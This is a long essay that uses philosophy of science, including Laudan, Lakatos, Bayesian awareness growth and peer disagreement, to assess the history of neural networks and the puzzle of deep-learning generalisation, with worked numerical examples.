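By Laudan's rule, a neural network researcher should have moved to symbolic AI, whose programs had already proved theorems in logic and geometry and played respectable draughts. She had no reason to accept either approach as an account of intelligence. Moving was good advice for most people, but there were two reasons to distrust symbolic AI's apparent rate of progress. Its successes came from small artificial worlds that the programmers had designed, and it had most of the money, so it would have solved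 more problems per year even if both approaches were equally promising. Comparing progress per researcher or per dollar would have been fairer.

The evidence was much too weak to justify abandoning networks almost entirely. Minsky and Papert had left open a well-defined mathematical question that a few people could have worked on with few resources. Paul Werbos described a workable answer in 1974, but it attracted little notice.

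In a similar case in medicine, a large 1954 study by E. Palmer seemed to refute the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and researchers largely dropped it until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium responsible in the 1980s. Šešelja reports that Palmer used a method specialists already knew to be unreliable. Minsky and Papert's proofs, by contrast, were sound, but people applied them to machines they did not cover.

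### Backpropagation and the view from 1988

Werbos's answer became well known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their own version. They used units whose output rises smoothly, because a unit with a threshold is either on or off, so a tiny change in one weight usually doesn't affect the output or show which way to adjust the weight. With smooth units, it is possible to calculate how much a slight change in each weight would change the final error. The calculation begins with the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, hence the name "backpropagation". Training then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

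Networks trained this way learned XOR and other functions that a single layer cannot represent. Larger applications soon followed. Cardon and colleagues describe NETtalk, a network with three layers and about 18,000 connections that turned written text into speech. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits using 9,298 examples from American postcodes, and banks later used the same approach to read the amounts on cheques.

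By 1988 the programme was progressive in Lakatos's sense. Researchers had kept its central claim from 1958 but changed the auxiliary assumptions about layers and training, and the new version could do things that the old one provably could not. Laudan's rule also favoured networks for anyone choosing what to work on. Expert systems, the most successful kind of symbolic AI, applied hundreds of if-then rules that programmers had collected from specialists. MYCIN, for example, used 600 rules to diagnose blood infections. A hospital that wanted a working program could reasonably have preferred an expert system. But the market for expert systems was collapsing because they had proved complicated to build and limited in use, and a young researcher had good reason to choose networks.

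When Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988, they were still doubtful. They objected, fairly, that methods that worked on small problems might fail on large ones. Success on XOR is almost as likely if backpropagation fails on large problems as if it succeeds on them, so it should barely change anyone's credence that the method will scale up. NETtalk and the postcode results were better evidence, but those tasks were still far from general vision or language. Pursuing networks was good advice in 1988 even for someone who thought Minsky and Papert were probably right.

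### The lean years and the view from 2005

The support-vector machine, a strong rival to neural networks, appeared in 1992. It separates two classes of examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them, and a mathematical device called a kernel allows the boundary to be curved. Finding this boundary is a convex problem, which means that a procedure that keeps improving its solution will reach the best one. When training a neural network, a similar procedure may stop at a solution that is worse than the best one. Support-vector machines also worked very well on small datasets, and most datasets were small at the time.

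Cardon and colleagues date the resulting winter for neural networks from 1995 to 2007. Conferences rejected papers on them, often because the method was not convex, and institutions rarely supported them. The small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio depended on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. One vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that only five laboratories in the world knew how to train these networks. He remembered LeCun visiting his laboratory with a ten-layer network that did no better than earlier ones. When the others pointed this out, LeCun said there was not enough data.

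Outsiders can't easily tell whether such an answer is an excuse or a prediction. If LeCun would have given the same answer however large the dataset was, it was an excuse, and his programme was degenerating. If he meant that networks would overtake their rivals once datasets grew, it was a new prediction that nobody could yet test properly. A researcher who wanted to keep an honest public record of the programme's progress could have made the prediction testable by writing down roughly how much data a network would need to outperform its rivals.

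In 2005, Lakatos would have called support-vector machines progressive and neural networks at best stalled, but he would have allowed the few researchers still working on neural networks to continue. Laudan's rule was harsher. Researchers should have both accepted and pursued support-vector machines, because these had the better record on the usual tests and were improving faster. Everyone who followed this rule would have left neural networks seven years before they became the more successful approach.

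Laudan's rule was not necessarily bad advice for a typical researcher in 2005, who might not have been able to train a deep network at all and could publish useful work on kernels. But the advice is the same for everyone, and a field can gain when a few people ignore it. How a community should divide its work is a separate question from what one person should believe or do.

The rule also measures progress under present conditions, but some of those conditions were changing predictably. According to Dotan and Milli, the computing power used to train neural networks had been doubling about every two years. Someone in 2005 who expected this to continue could have predicted about eleven times as much by 2012. They could also have seen that the web was producing far more images and text than the standard tests contained. Both trends were reasons to ask which method would do best with ten or a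 hundred times the resources, though neither guaranteed that it would be neural networks.

By 2009, a researcher who had left neural networks in 2005 had good reason to look again. In 2007 the organisers of a leading machine-learning conference turned down the group's proposals, so the group held its own meeting in a Vancouver hotel. There LeCun presented several results in which neural networks beat support-vector machines. He argued that if a method works without a guarantee, the theory that supplies the guarantees is the wrong one to rely on. In 2009 another group showed that graphics cards, which carry out many simple calculations at once, could train a network up to 70 times faster.

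### The 2012 result

AlexNet beat the 2012 runner-up by about ten percentage points, but earlier years' results are just as important for Laudan's rule because they show whether the older methods were still improving. Dotan and Milli give 25.8% as the best error rate before AlexNet, when nobody had yet entered a deep network. The 2012 runner-up, which still relied on hand-designed features, had a slightly worse error rate of 26.2%. The older methods had stopped improving in this competition, though a single competition can be misleading.

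AlexNet confirmed what LeCun had said about data. Its makers had changed some details of the network, used two graphics cards and trained it on far more images, but they had kept the central claim. The vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed remembers Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, asking LeCun whether the models were really so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun answering that they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating, but the similarity explains why the result was such a success by Lakatos's standard. Supporters had for years blamed the failures of networks on a shortage of data and computing power, and the networks won once that shortage ended.

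The same witness remembers that leading vision researchers were shocked to see ten years of careful work more or less thrown out, and that the young man presenting the result could not answer some of their questions. This is one person's memory six years later, and his error rates differ a little from the official ones, but like Malik he describes an audience that was impressed and still had doubts.

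By Laudan's rule, a vision researcher in October 2012 should have started to pursue neural networks without yet accepting them for every task, because hand-designed features still had the longer record on problems such as finding several objects in one photograph. This was good advice, and Malik's colleagues did something close to it. Within two years, networks also had a strong record on those problems, so it was time to accept them.

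An attentive researcher could have started even earlier, since the programme's rate of progress made it worth pursuing by mid-2012 at the latest. Dotan and Milli point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland won four computer vision competitions with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012. Networks had also produced promising results in speech recognition.

Lakatos would have been slower to call the competition decisive. He thought an experiment becomes crucial only in retrospect, once the losing side has tried and failed to recover. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his two-slit experiment showed light to be a wave, but physicists agreed only after Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave theory much further and supporters of the particle theory could not match it. Supporters of hand-designed features were likewise entitled to attempt a comeback after 2012. Almost every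 team in the 2014 competition used deep networks, which made clear that the comeback was not happening.

### Which problems count as progress

Schmidhuber's team had already won four times, but the ImageNet result had much more influence. Dotan and Milli think the size of the dataset was an important reason. In 2010, the older PASCAL competition had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images, while ImageNet had 1,000 categories and over 1.4 million images. When Li's team first presented ImageNet in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would want thousands of categories when programs could not yet recognise one kind of object well.

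Dotan and Milli conclude more generally that which of two methods is "better" can depend on how much data and computing power we assume. One method may do better with little data, for example, and another with a lot. The 2012 result therefore proved deep networks superior only if we assume that the right tests are those with plenty of data and computing power, which researchers came to favour afterwards.

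That assumption involves values. Expensive hardware favours rich companies and countries, and large computations use a lot of energy. Collecting data about people can threaten their privacy. A deep network is usually harder to inspect than a simpler model, which matters if it helps decide who gets a loan. Someone who cares a lot about these things may reasonably measure progress by accuracy for a given amount of computation, or by accuracy among models that people can understand.

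This is a good argument against saying without qualification that one type of model is better than another, but it does not make the result itself a matter of values. Given 1.2 million labelled images and two graphics cards, AlexNet made far fewer errors than its rivals, and an environmentalist has to accept that too. Values matter when a researcher decides how to respond to the result. A doctor with 300 scans of a rare disease might have had no reason in 2012 to give up her support-vector machine, even if she fully accepted the AlexNet paper.

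Dotan and Milli also argue that a successful type of model helps create the conditions it needs. As deep learning became popular, companies built free software for it and designed chips for its calculations, which made networks even easier to train and attracted more people to them. Some of deep learning's progress after 2012 therefore came from the resources invested in it, as some of symbolic AI's did in the 1960s. Deep learning still earned its lead, since it overtook its rivals in 2012, when they had more researchers. But its later successes are weaker evidence of its advantage than their number suggests.

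Rich Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, reached a more sweeping conclusion in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argued that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power, mainly search and learning, had beaten methods that depended on human knowledge of the task. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each case, he wrote, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, which helped at first but held them back later. One of the French deep learning pioneers whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed had seen the same pattern in speech, handwriting and text.

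If Sutton is right, a researcher should judge methods more by how they improve as computing power grows and less by which is ahead today. That would have been a useful correction to Laudan's rule in 2005. But Sutton chose his examples after he knew which methods had won, and those methods still used human knowledge. LeCun's networks examined an image in small overlapping patches because he knew that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Cardon and colleagues conclude that human ingenuity moved from designing features to designing networks. They describe researchers choosing the number of layers, the connections and much else by trial and error.

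Sutton's lesson also gives little guidance about timing. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew about three million times between 1969 and 2012. Someone who understood the lesson in 1969 would have backed the right approach, but could still have spent a whole career without enough computing power to show that it worked.

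## Revising beliefs when the new theory had not been thought of

When Stas and Marignac argued about Prout's hypothesis in 1860, neither had thought of the explanation that turned out to be right. They were worse off than a researcher choosing between symbolic AI and neural networks in 1969, who had at least heard of both.

A researcher can't use Bayes' rule to revise her belief in a theory she has never considered, because the rule multiplies the odds she already gives a theory, and she hasn't assigned any to this one. When she hears of the theory, her list of possibilities grows, which philosophers call awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that Bayes' rule was never meant for this kind of learning. The rule is for ordinary evidence, which shifts credence among possibilities already on the list.

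### Leaving room for something else

A researcher can prepare for such surprises by reserving some credence for a catch-all, the hypothesis that some theory not on her list is true. Shimony gave an early version of this advice when he suggested leaving a fairly large share of credence for theories not yet considered.

In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), the philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a historical reason for making the share large. Other philosophers had worried that every theory might have a rival that makes the same predictions, so that no evidence could separate them. For example, Newton's laws predict the same observations whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Stanford found few convincing examples of this kind, but he thought there was still a problem if a rival fits all the evidence collected so far, even if later evidence could separate the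 two theories. If scientists have repeatedly failed to think of such rivals, they are probably failing to think of some now.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces theories of motion from Aristotle to Descartes, Newton and modern physics. The evidence that supported each theory in its day also supported the later ones, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford (2006), in *Exceeding Our Grasp*, drew his main cases from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin supposed that each part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and help build the same part in the child. On Stanford's account, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material.

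A record of overturned theories in a field may be a reason to lower credence in its current theory, even if nobody has thought of a rival. An insurer can likewise expect a driver who has had three accidents to have another without knowing how it will happen. Many philosophers, including Philip Kitcher, think instead that a merely possible rival is no reason to doubt a good theory. Kitcher writes, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". This is sensible advice about what to work on, since nobody can work on a theory that nobody has described, but it is less convincing about credence.

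Still, a theory that is replaced is rarely wrong about everything. A physicist in 1850 should have reserved a lot of credence for the possibility that Newton was wrong about the nature of space and time, but very little for the possibility that his predictions about cannonballs would fail.

Steele and Stefánsson have a different doubt about the catch-all. To know what "everything else" covers, a researcher would apparently need some grasp of all the possibilities, including those she cannot describe. They allow that she may give credence to something this vague, but deny that rationality requires her to. The catch-all also poses a practical difficulty, which the essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* compares to a murder mystery. Until a detective has some idea how a suspect could have carried out the murder, he can't judge how probable the clues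 are if that suspect is guilty. "Someone I haven't thought of" is even harder to test against the clues.

### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for awareness growth in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When a new possibility appears, a researcher should keep the ratios between her credences in the old ones. If P is her credence before she hears of the new possibility and P⁺ is her credence afterwards, then for any two incompatible theories A and B that she already took seriously:

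P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.6 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.1 in the catch-all. After a colleague describes a new theory, N, the researcher moves 0.05 from the catch-all to N. Her credences in A and B don't change, so their ratio is still 2 to 1. Then an experiment gives a result that is very improbable under both A and B.

| | Before N | After N | Probability of the result | Product | After the result |
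|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.0060 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.0030 | 0.08 |
| N | none | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0250 | 0.68 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 0.0365, and N's share of that is about 0.68. She now considers N, which she had not heard of a week earlier, the most probable theory, and her probability for A has fallen from 0.6 to 0.16.

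A colleague who had reserved nothing for the catch-all could not have reached this conclusion by updating. Suppose he started with 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B. The result is equally improbable on both, so it leaves his credences unchanged, and a hundred more results like it would do the same. He also can't use Bayes' rule to give N any credence, because he was certain that either A or B was true, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Reverse Bayesianism does allow him to scale A and B down together to make room for N, but his reason would be that he should not have been certain, rather than anything he had observed.

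Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule also doesn't determine how much credence N should get. If the researcher had moved only 0.01 to N, her final credence in N would have been 0.27, and if she had moved 0.001, it would have been about 0.03. Both choices, like her original one, keep the ratio of A to B the same.

Suppose instead that the result had come first, before anyone had thought of N. She could not have calculated the probability of the result if A and B were both false, but she could see that both theories had made it very improbable. Even if she had guessed only 0.1 for the probability she could not calculate, her probability for the catch-all would have risen from 0.1 to 0.53. She would then have thought it more likely than not that every theory she knew was false, which is close to what Kuhn meant by a crisis.

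### When the ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson think reverse Bayesianism works when the new possibility has no bearing on the relative probabilities of the old ones, but fails as a general rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You conclude they are having an affair. Then someone suggests they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities you had already considered has changed.

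Suppose, for example, that before that evening your credence was 0.05 that they were having an affair and 0.95 that they were friends. You thought the visit had a probability of 0.5 if they were having an affair, but only 0.02 if they were friends, because you could think of no reason for a friend to be there secretly. After the visit, your credence in an affair should be 0.57. But the party gives friends a good reason to meet in secret. If this raises the probability of the visit given friendship to 0.1, your credence in an affair should have been 0.21. The party is a possibility you had overlooked within friendship, rather than a third alternative to friendship and an affair, so it changes how probable the visit was if they were friends.

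Steele and Stefánsson use Einstein's special theory of relativity as their scientific example. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion. Once they learned of and accepted Einstein's theory, they became more confident that it does not. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) make the related objection that a person can learn something about the world from the mere fact that a possibility exists, and so change her other beliefs.

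Defenders of the rule can reply that such cases involve two steps. First the list grows and the ratios stay the same, and then ordinary learning changes the ratios. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) models such a combination. Steele and Stefánsson call the second step odd and spontaneous, because no new evidence causes it. In the party example, though, the visit itself is an obvious source. You can go back to your credences before the visit, add the party to the list while keeping the ratio of affair to friendship at 5 to 95, and then judge the visit again. This saves the rule here, but it requires you to reconstruct what you would have thought without evidence that you already have.

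### Support from facts already known

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour raised a similar difficulty, now called the problem of old evidence. If a researcher already knows a fact, its probability for her is 1 whichever theory is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the fact cannot support any theory. But physicists rightly counted the drift in Mercury's orbit as evidence for Einstein's general theory of relativity, although astronomers had known about it for more than fifty years.

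She could use the probability the fact would have had if she had not known it. Alternatively, Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that she does learn something new, which is that the theory implies the fact. Both answers let her give N the credence it deserved before the experiment and then apply the result, so N ends at 0.68 in the worked example whether the theory or the result came first.

This is hard to do honestly when someone designed N to fit the result. Suppose N contains a number that its inventor could have set to fit any of a hundred different results. The 0.05 should then cover all hundred versions of N. If they were equally plausible, the version that fits starts at only 0.0005, and its credence after the result is below 0.02. Einstein's explanation of Mercury's drift was impressive because his theory had no number he could adjust to produce the right answer.

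### The surprising success of very large networks

Machine learning also had a well-known fact that no theory explained. A model generalises if it predicts well on examples that it did not see in training. Statisticians had long expected a model to generalise badly if it had enough adjustable numbers to fit any data. For example, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any ten points, but it usually swings wildly between them. Textbooks taught that as a model grows, its error on new examples first falls, because it captures more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit accidents of the training data. One textbook said that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly". Yet large neural networks had far more adjustable numbers than training examples and generalised well. According to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*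 (2022), researchers had known about this gap between expectation and results at least since work by Peter Bartlett in 1996.

The expectation drew support from a body of mathematics called statistical learning theory. One of its measures, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of training examples, a theorem guarantees that error on new examples will be close to training error. The theorem gives no guarantee when the VC dimension is large, and many people wrongly took this to mean that the model would do badly.

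Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues sharpened the puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and replaced the labels with random ones. The labels now had no relation to the photographs, so a network could only memorise them. One network with about 1.6 million weights memorised every label, but it did no better than chance (10%) on new photographs. The same network trained on the true labels got about 89% of new photographs right.

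The obvious explanations for the network's success had been that its structure ruled out most bad solutions, or that engineers constrained it with regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. The experiment was evidence against both. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, and other writers note that the structure evidently did not stop the network from fitting noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the network could in effect represent only simple patterns, it would have made many training errors on the random labels. Regularisation was not the explanation either, because without it the network still got about 86% of new photographs right.

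In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that error on new data can fall again as models grow past the size at which they can fit all their training examples. In one experiment they trained networks of different sizes on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. The error on new digits was highest at around 40,000 weights, just about enough to fit all the training images, and larger networks did better again. The researchers called the whole curve "double descent" because the error falls and rises to a peak, as in the textbook curve, and then falls a second time.

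A small example shows how extra weights can help. Suppose a model must output 1 for its only training example, which has one feature with the value 0.1. The only weight that works is 10, so a chance difference of 0.1 in that feature in a new example changes the prediction by 1. If the example also has a second feature with the value 1, many pairs of weights fit. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.1 and 1, so the same difference in either feature changes the prediction by at most 0.1. Very few sets of weights fit the training data perfectly at the peak, but many do beyond it, and training can end at a less extreme one.

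### Whether these results refuted learning theory

Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers needed to rethink generalisation, and they repeated the claim in the title of an extended version published in 2021. Wilson, a computer scientist at New York University, disagrees. He argues that simple models show the same behaviour and that decades-old theory covers it.

Wilson's main example is a curve with 150 powers of x, trained with a penalty that gets heavier for higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is nearly straight, because a straight line fits them with the lowest penalty. If the data are pure noise, the higher powers let the curve pass through every point. The curve can therefore fit anything and still generalise when the data follow a simple pattern. Wilson also reproduced Zhang and colleagues' results for partly random labels with a Gaussian process,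 an older statistical method that isn't a neural network. He traces double descent to a 1989 paper by Manfred Opper and colleagues, 30 years before Belkin's 2019 paper, and notes that Belkin's paper found it in models other than neural networks.

The theory he has in mind judges the particular model that training produces, whereas the VC dimension judges everything that the class of models could have fitted. Before seeing the data, a theorist gives each possible model a weight P, with larger weights for simpler models. With n training examples, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

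error on new examples ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A common choice is to set P to roughly 2⁻ᵏ for a model that takes k bits to store. Suppose a network trained on the 50,000 true labels makes no training errors and compresses to 8,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, its error on new photographs is at most about 24%. A network that has memorised random labels has to contain those labels, which takes about 166,000 bits. The formula then gives a limit of 107%, which guarantees nothing. The calculation does not use the number of weights. Wilson cites a real limit of this kind from 2022, which was 16.6% for a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10.

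This is a good answer to the claim that no existing theory could tell the two cases apart, but a weaker explanation of why networks generalise. The formula applies to a trained network once someone has compressed it, but does not explain why training produces a network that compresses so well. Wilson accepts that this is an open question, especially why larger networks seem to be simpler after training. He suggests that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, so training is likely to find a simple one. In support, he cites an experiment in which researchers tried random weights until a set fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones.

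*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, written three years before Wilson's paper, said that nobody had yet found a satisfactory explanation. Both papers can be right if a satisfactory explanation has to include why training finds simple solutions.

The random-label experiment refuted the assumption that researchers had used to apply the theorems of learning theory, namely that a model's ability to fit arbitrary data shows how badly it will do on new data. Counting parameters was the crudest version of this assumption, but the VC dimension fails in the same way. The theorems themselves are proved, so the experiment could not have refuted them. This means that logic can, unusually, identify what was wrong, which was an auxiliary assumption in Duhem's terms.

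Wilson's defence would look suspicious by Lakatos's standard if it only explained results that were already known. Researchers mostly calculated the limits for real networks after 2016, although the underlying mathematics was much older. But the newer work has also produced findings that parameter counting would not have suggested. For example, larger networks can compress to a smaller size after training than small ones can.

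A theorist in 2017 should therefore have given up the general warning against models that fit their training data perfectly, but kept the theorems. She had less reason to change her advice to someone fitting a modest model to a small dataset, because a model near the peak, just large enough to fit its training data, can predict poorly on new data. Engineers had little to change, because they had always tested their networks on examples held back from training.

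How far a researcher should have moved towards the view that the field needed a new theory depends on what she had read. Many people in 2016 knew of no existing theory that could explain the result, so it made sense for them to put more credence in this catch-all view. But some researchers had worked for decades with models that had more parameters than data points, and David MacKay wrote in 1995 that Bayesians commonly fitted them. A theorist who then came across this work should have changed what she expected to see if existing theory was adequate, and so also changed the ratio of her credence in that view to her credence in the catch-all. The older mathematics was already published, unlike Stanford's unconceived alternatives, which are theories that nobody has thought of.

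## What to do when an equally qualified expert disagrees

Zhang and colleagues thought researchers needed to rethink generalisation, while Wilson thinks decades-old theory already explains it. A theorist who has read both and agrees with Wilson still knows that capable people disagree with her. Philosophers who ask whether this should lower her confidence usually begin with a much simpler disagreement.

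Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines having dinner with four friends. They all agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill equally. He works out in his head that each person owes $43, but one friend gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, she was right as often as he was. Neither is especially tired or has drunk more than the other. They are therefore epistemic peers, people who are about equally well informed and competent on a question. Christensen thinks he should consider the two answers roughly equally likely to be correct.

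For example, suppose each friend gets such sums right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that he is right and she is wrong is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the probability of the reverse is the same. The probability that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Since their answers differ, one of these three things must have happened, so her answer lowers the probability that he is right from 0.95 to 0.0475/0.0975, or about 0.49.

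Suppose a man works out a bill and an equally capable friend gets a different answer. Her answer gives him higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well he judged the evidence he already had, but no new information about the bill. Philosophers call moving towards a peer's view conciliation, and keeping one's own steadfastness.

### Giving a peer's view equal weight

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which someone who disagrees with a peer should think they are both equally likely to be right. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of races and never learn the official results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that he was right whenever they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, he would expect to have been right in about seventy, and could conclude that he was the better judge without checking any of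 the results. Elga finds this absurd, so he denies that the 70% confidence was reasonable.

The view allows one judge to trust himself more in special circumstances, such as when the other cannot think straight in hot weather and the day is hot. Christensen could also have kept his answer if his friend had announced that each of them owed $450, which was more than the whole bill. Checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she evidently had not done it. This reason for suspecting her does not depend on his own sum. He could not reasonably argue that she must be wrong because the answer is $43, since she could argue the same way from her answer of $45.

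Being very sure of a view is not enough reason to stay that sure when an equally qualified expert disagrees. Someone who adds up the numbers on a friend's lottery ticket may be 99.9999% sure that it lost. Christensen thinks this person should become much less sure if the friend then adds up the numbers and finds that it won.

### Kelly's objection and the right-reasons view

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view, on which equally qualified people who disagree should split the difference, ignores the original evidence. Suppose two people study the same evidence and one gives a hypothesis a credence of 0.2 while the other gives it 0.8. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5, even if the evidence clearly supported 0.2 and the second person had misread it. Or suppose the evidence supports 0.3, but both misread it and arrive at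 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is then the reasonable credence for both. Kelly thinks two people should not be able to make a baseless opinion reasonable by averaging their credences.

One alternative is the right-reasons view, which Kelly had come close to defending in 2005. On this view, whoever judged the original evidence correctly may ignore the peer's disagreement, and the peer should fully adopt their conclusion. Kelly's later paper gives a good counterexample. A mathematician proves a famous conjecture and is practically certain of her result. She then shows the proof to several colleagues, who all independently judge it unsound. The proof is in fact correct, but it would be unreasonable for her to remain as certain as she was before.

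Kelly therefore defends a total evidence view, on which people should take account of both the original evidence and what their peers made of it. The person who correctly started at 0.2 should perhaps move up a little, while the one at 0.8 should move down a lot. But each thinks he read the evidence correctly, so each will expect the other to move more. Kelly can reply that his view describes what is reasonable, and that people who misread evidence will often misapply any rule. That is fair, but it gives them little guidance. If they can look at the evidence again, as the diners in the restaurant could by redoing the calculation on paper, they should do that before they compromise.

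### Reasons to hold firm

Defenders of steadfastness often argue that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable opinion. This is plausible if people can reasonably weigh Kuhn's criteria differently, as the two astronomers of 1560 did. Kelly suspects that the equal weight view is correct only if every body of evidence supports exactly one credence, which he considers a very strong claim. If one person has a credence of 0.7 and another has a slightly lower one, and both know that both credences are reasonable, he sees no reason for either person to revise theirs.

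Christensen tests this idea with two doctors who have studied the same patient. One theory of the illness is simpler, and the other fits the data slightly better. The doctor who cares more about simplicity gives the simpler theory a 65% probability, and her colleague gives it 35%. If that theory calls for an excruciating treatment, she could hardly prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's opinion just as well. This argument is persuasive when the gap between the two opinions is wide and a patient's life depends on the answer, but it doesn't refute Kelly's example, in which the gap is tiny.

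Tebben (2013), in *Peer Disagreement and the Limits of Coherent Error Attribution*, recommends standing firm in a single disagreement with a single peer, but giving ground when the disagreements recur or involve many peers. Tebben argues that someone who admits an error of reasoning gains some evidence that her reasoning is unreliable, including the reasoning that led her to admit the error. She can avoid this by blaming her peer, but she cannot blame him twenty times in a row and still believe that he is generally rational. The advice to give ground is sensible, but the advice to stand firm seems too generous to her, because admitting one slip in arithmetic does little to undermine anyone's trust in their own reasoning.

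Conciliation may also undermine itself. As Weatherson points out, able philosophers reject the equal weight view. Someone who follows it should therefore lose confidence in it, and may end up favouring a rival rule of standing firm. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a rule of conciliating about everything gives incoherent advice. He replies that people can still conciliate on many matters, as long as they do not conciliate about disagreement itself.

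This exemption looks like special pleading, but any rule for revising beliefs would fail if following it meant adopting a different rule. The objection also gives Christensen little reason to favor his own answer at the restaurant, because doubts about a general theory of disagreement do not make it more likely that his friend got the sum wrong. In an interview with the philosophy site 3:16 AM, he joked that he was probably a bit more confident in conciliationism than it allowed him to be.

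### Averaging and pooling

Taking a peer seriously does not always mean averaging your credence with theirs. Suppose two experts both start with a credence of 0.5 in a theory, and after studying the evidence each reaches 0.8. Each expert's odds have risen from 1 to 4, so each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If they studied the same evidence and read it correctly, both should stay at 0.8. They can be more confident that neither made a mistake, but they have no further evidence about the theory.

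If the two experts studied separate evidence, and their results are independent given whether the theory is true, they should multiply their likelihood ratios. With even prior odds and a ratio of 4 from each expert, the odds become 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, a credence of about 0.94. Averaging their credences would give 0.8 whether their evidence was shared or separate, and if it was separate, averaging would discard half of their evidence.

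The vision researcher who raised her credence that learned features would win from 0.1 to 0.4 in 2012 could have had a similar conversation. Suppose a colleague in another part of the field had also moved from 0.1 to 0.4, because of an independent result that the vision researcher had not heard of. Each result multiplied the odds by 6, so together the results raise the odds from 1/9 to 4, a credence of 0.8. After talking to each other, both researchers should think the claim is probably true, even though each had thought it was more likely false.

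When experts disagree, pooling their evidence also gives a different result from averaging their credences. If two experts both start at 0.5, and separate evidence moves one to 0.8 and the other to 0.3, the pooled credence is 0.63, whereas the average is 0.55. Researchers can pool their evidence only if they know each other's starting credences and how far their evidence overlaps, so they should compare their evidence as well as their conclusions.

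### When the camps disagree about standards

The friends at the restaurant can compare their records because they agree about how to check a sum. In a paradigm change, the two camps may disagree about how to check each other's work. When neural networks were out of favor, for example, many reviewers insisted on the guarantees that convex methods provide, but LeCun did not. A reviewer who judged LeCun's competence by his respect for those guarantees would have assumed that they were necessary, which was the point in dispute.

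Borge and Lo Guercio (2021), in *Learning from Scientific Disagreement*, argue that scientists may hold firm in disputes such as the one over how much weight doctors should give to randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. They deny that a scientist must always set aside her own reasoning when she judges an opponent. If she set aside all her beliefs about what makes good evidence, it is hard to see how she could judge him. But because her judgement depends on those beliefs, she lacks neutral grounds for thinking that she is more reliable than he is.

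Elga tries to reach a similar result while keeping the equal weight view. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends with opposite politics who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also argued about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions, so even if she sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too. Beth is not her peer on this subject, so Ann need not give Beth's opinion equal weight.

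Elga accepts that if a friend has been wrong often enough about related matters, her disagreement should make a person more confident. A scientific camp could use this to treat all opposition as confirmation. But Elga's example of the race judges counts against doing so. Ann has marked Beth wrong on a series of questions where they disagreed, much as the judge decided he was right about most of the disputed races. Elga could answer that Ann has reasons for each of those verdicts and may never have considered Beth a peer about such questions. But Beth has reasons too, and if Ann set aside the whole group of disputed questions instead of just one, she might have no evidence left that she is the better judge.

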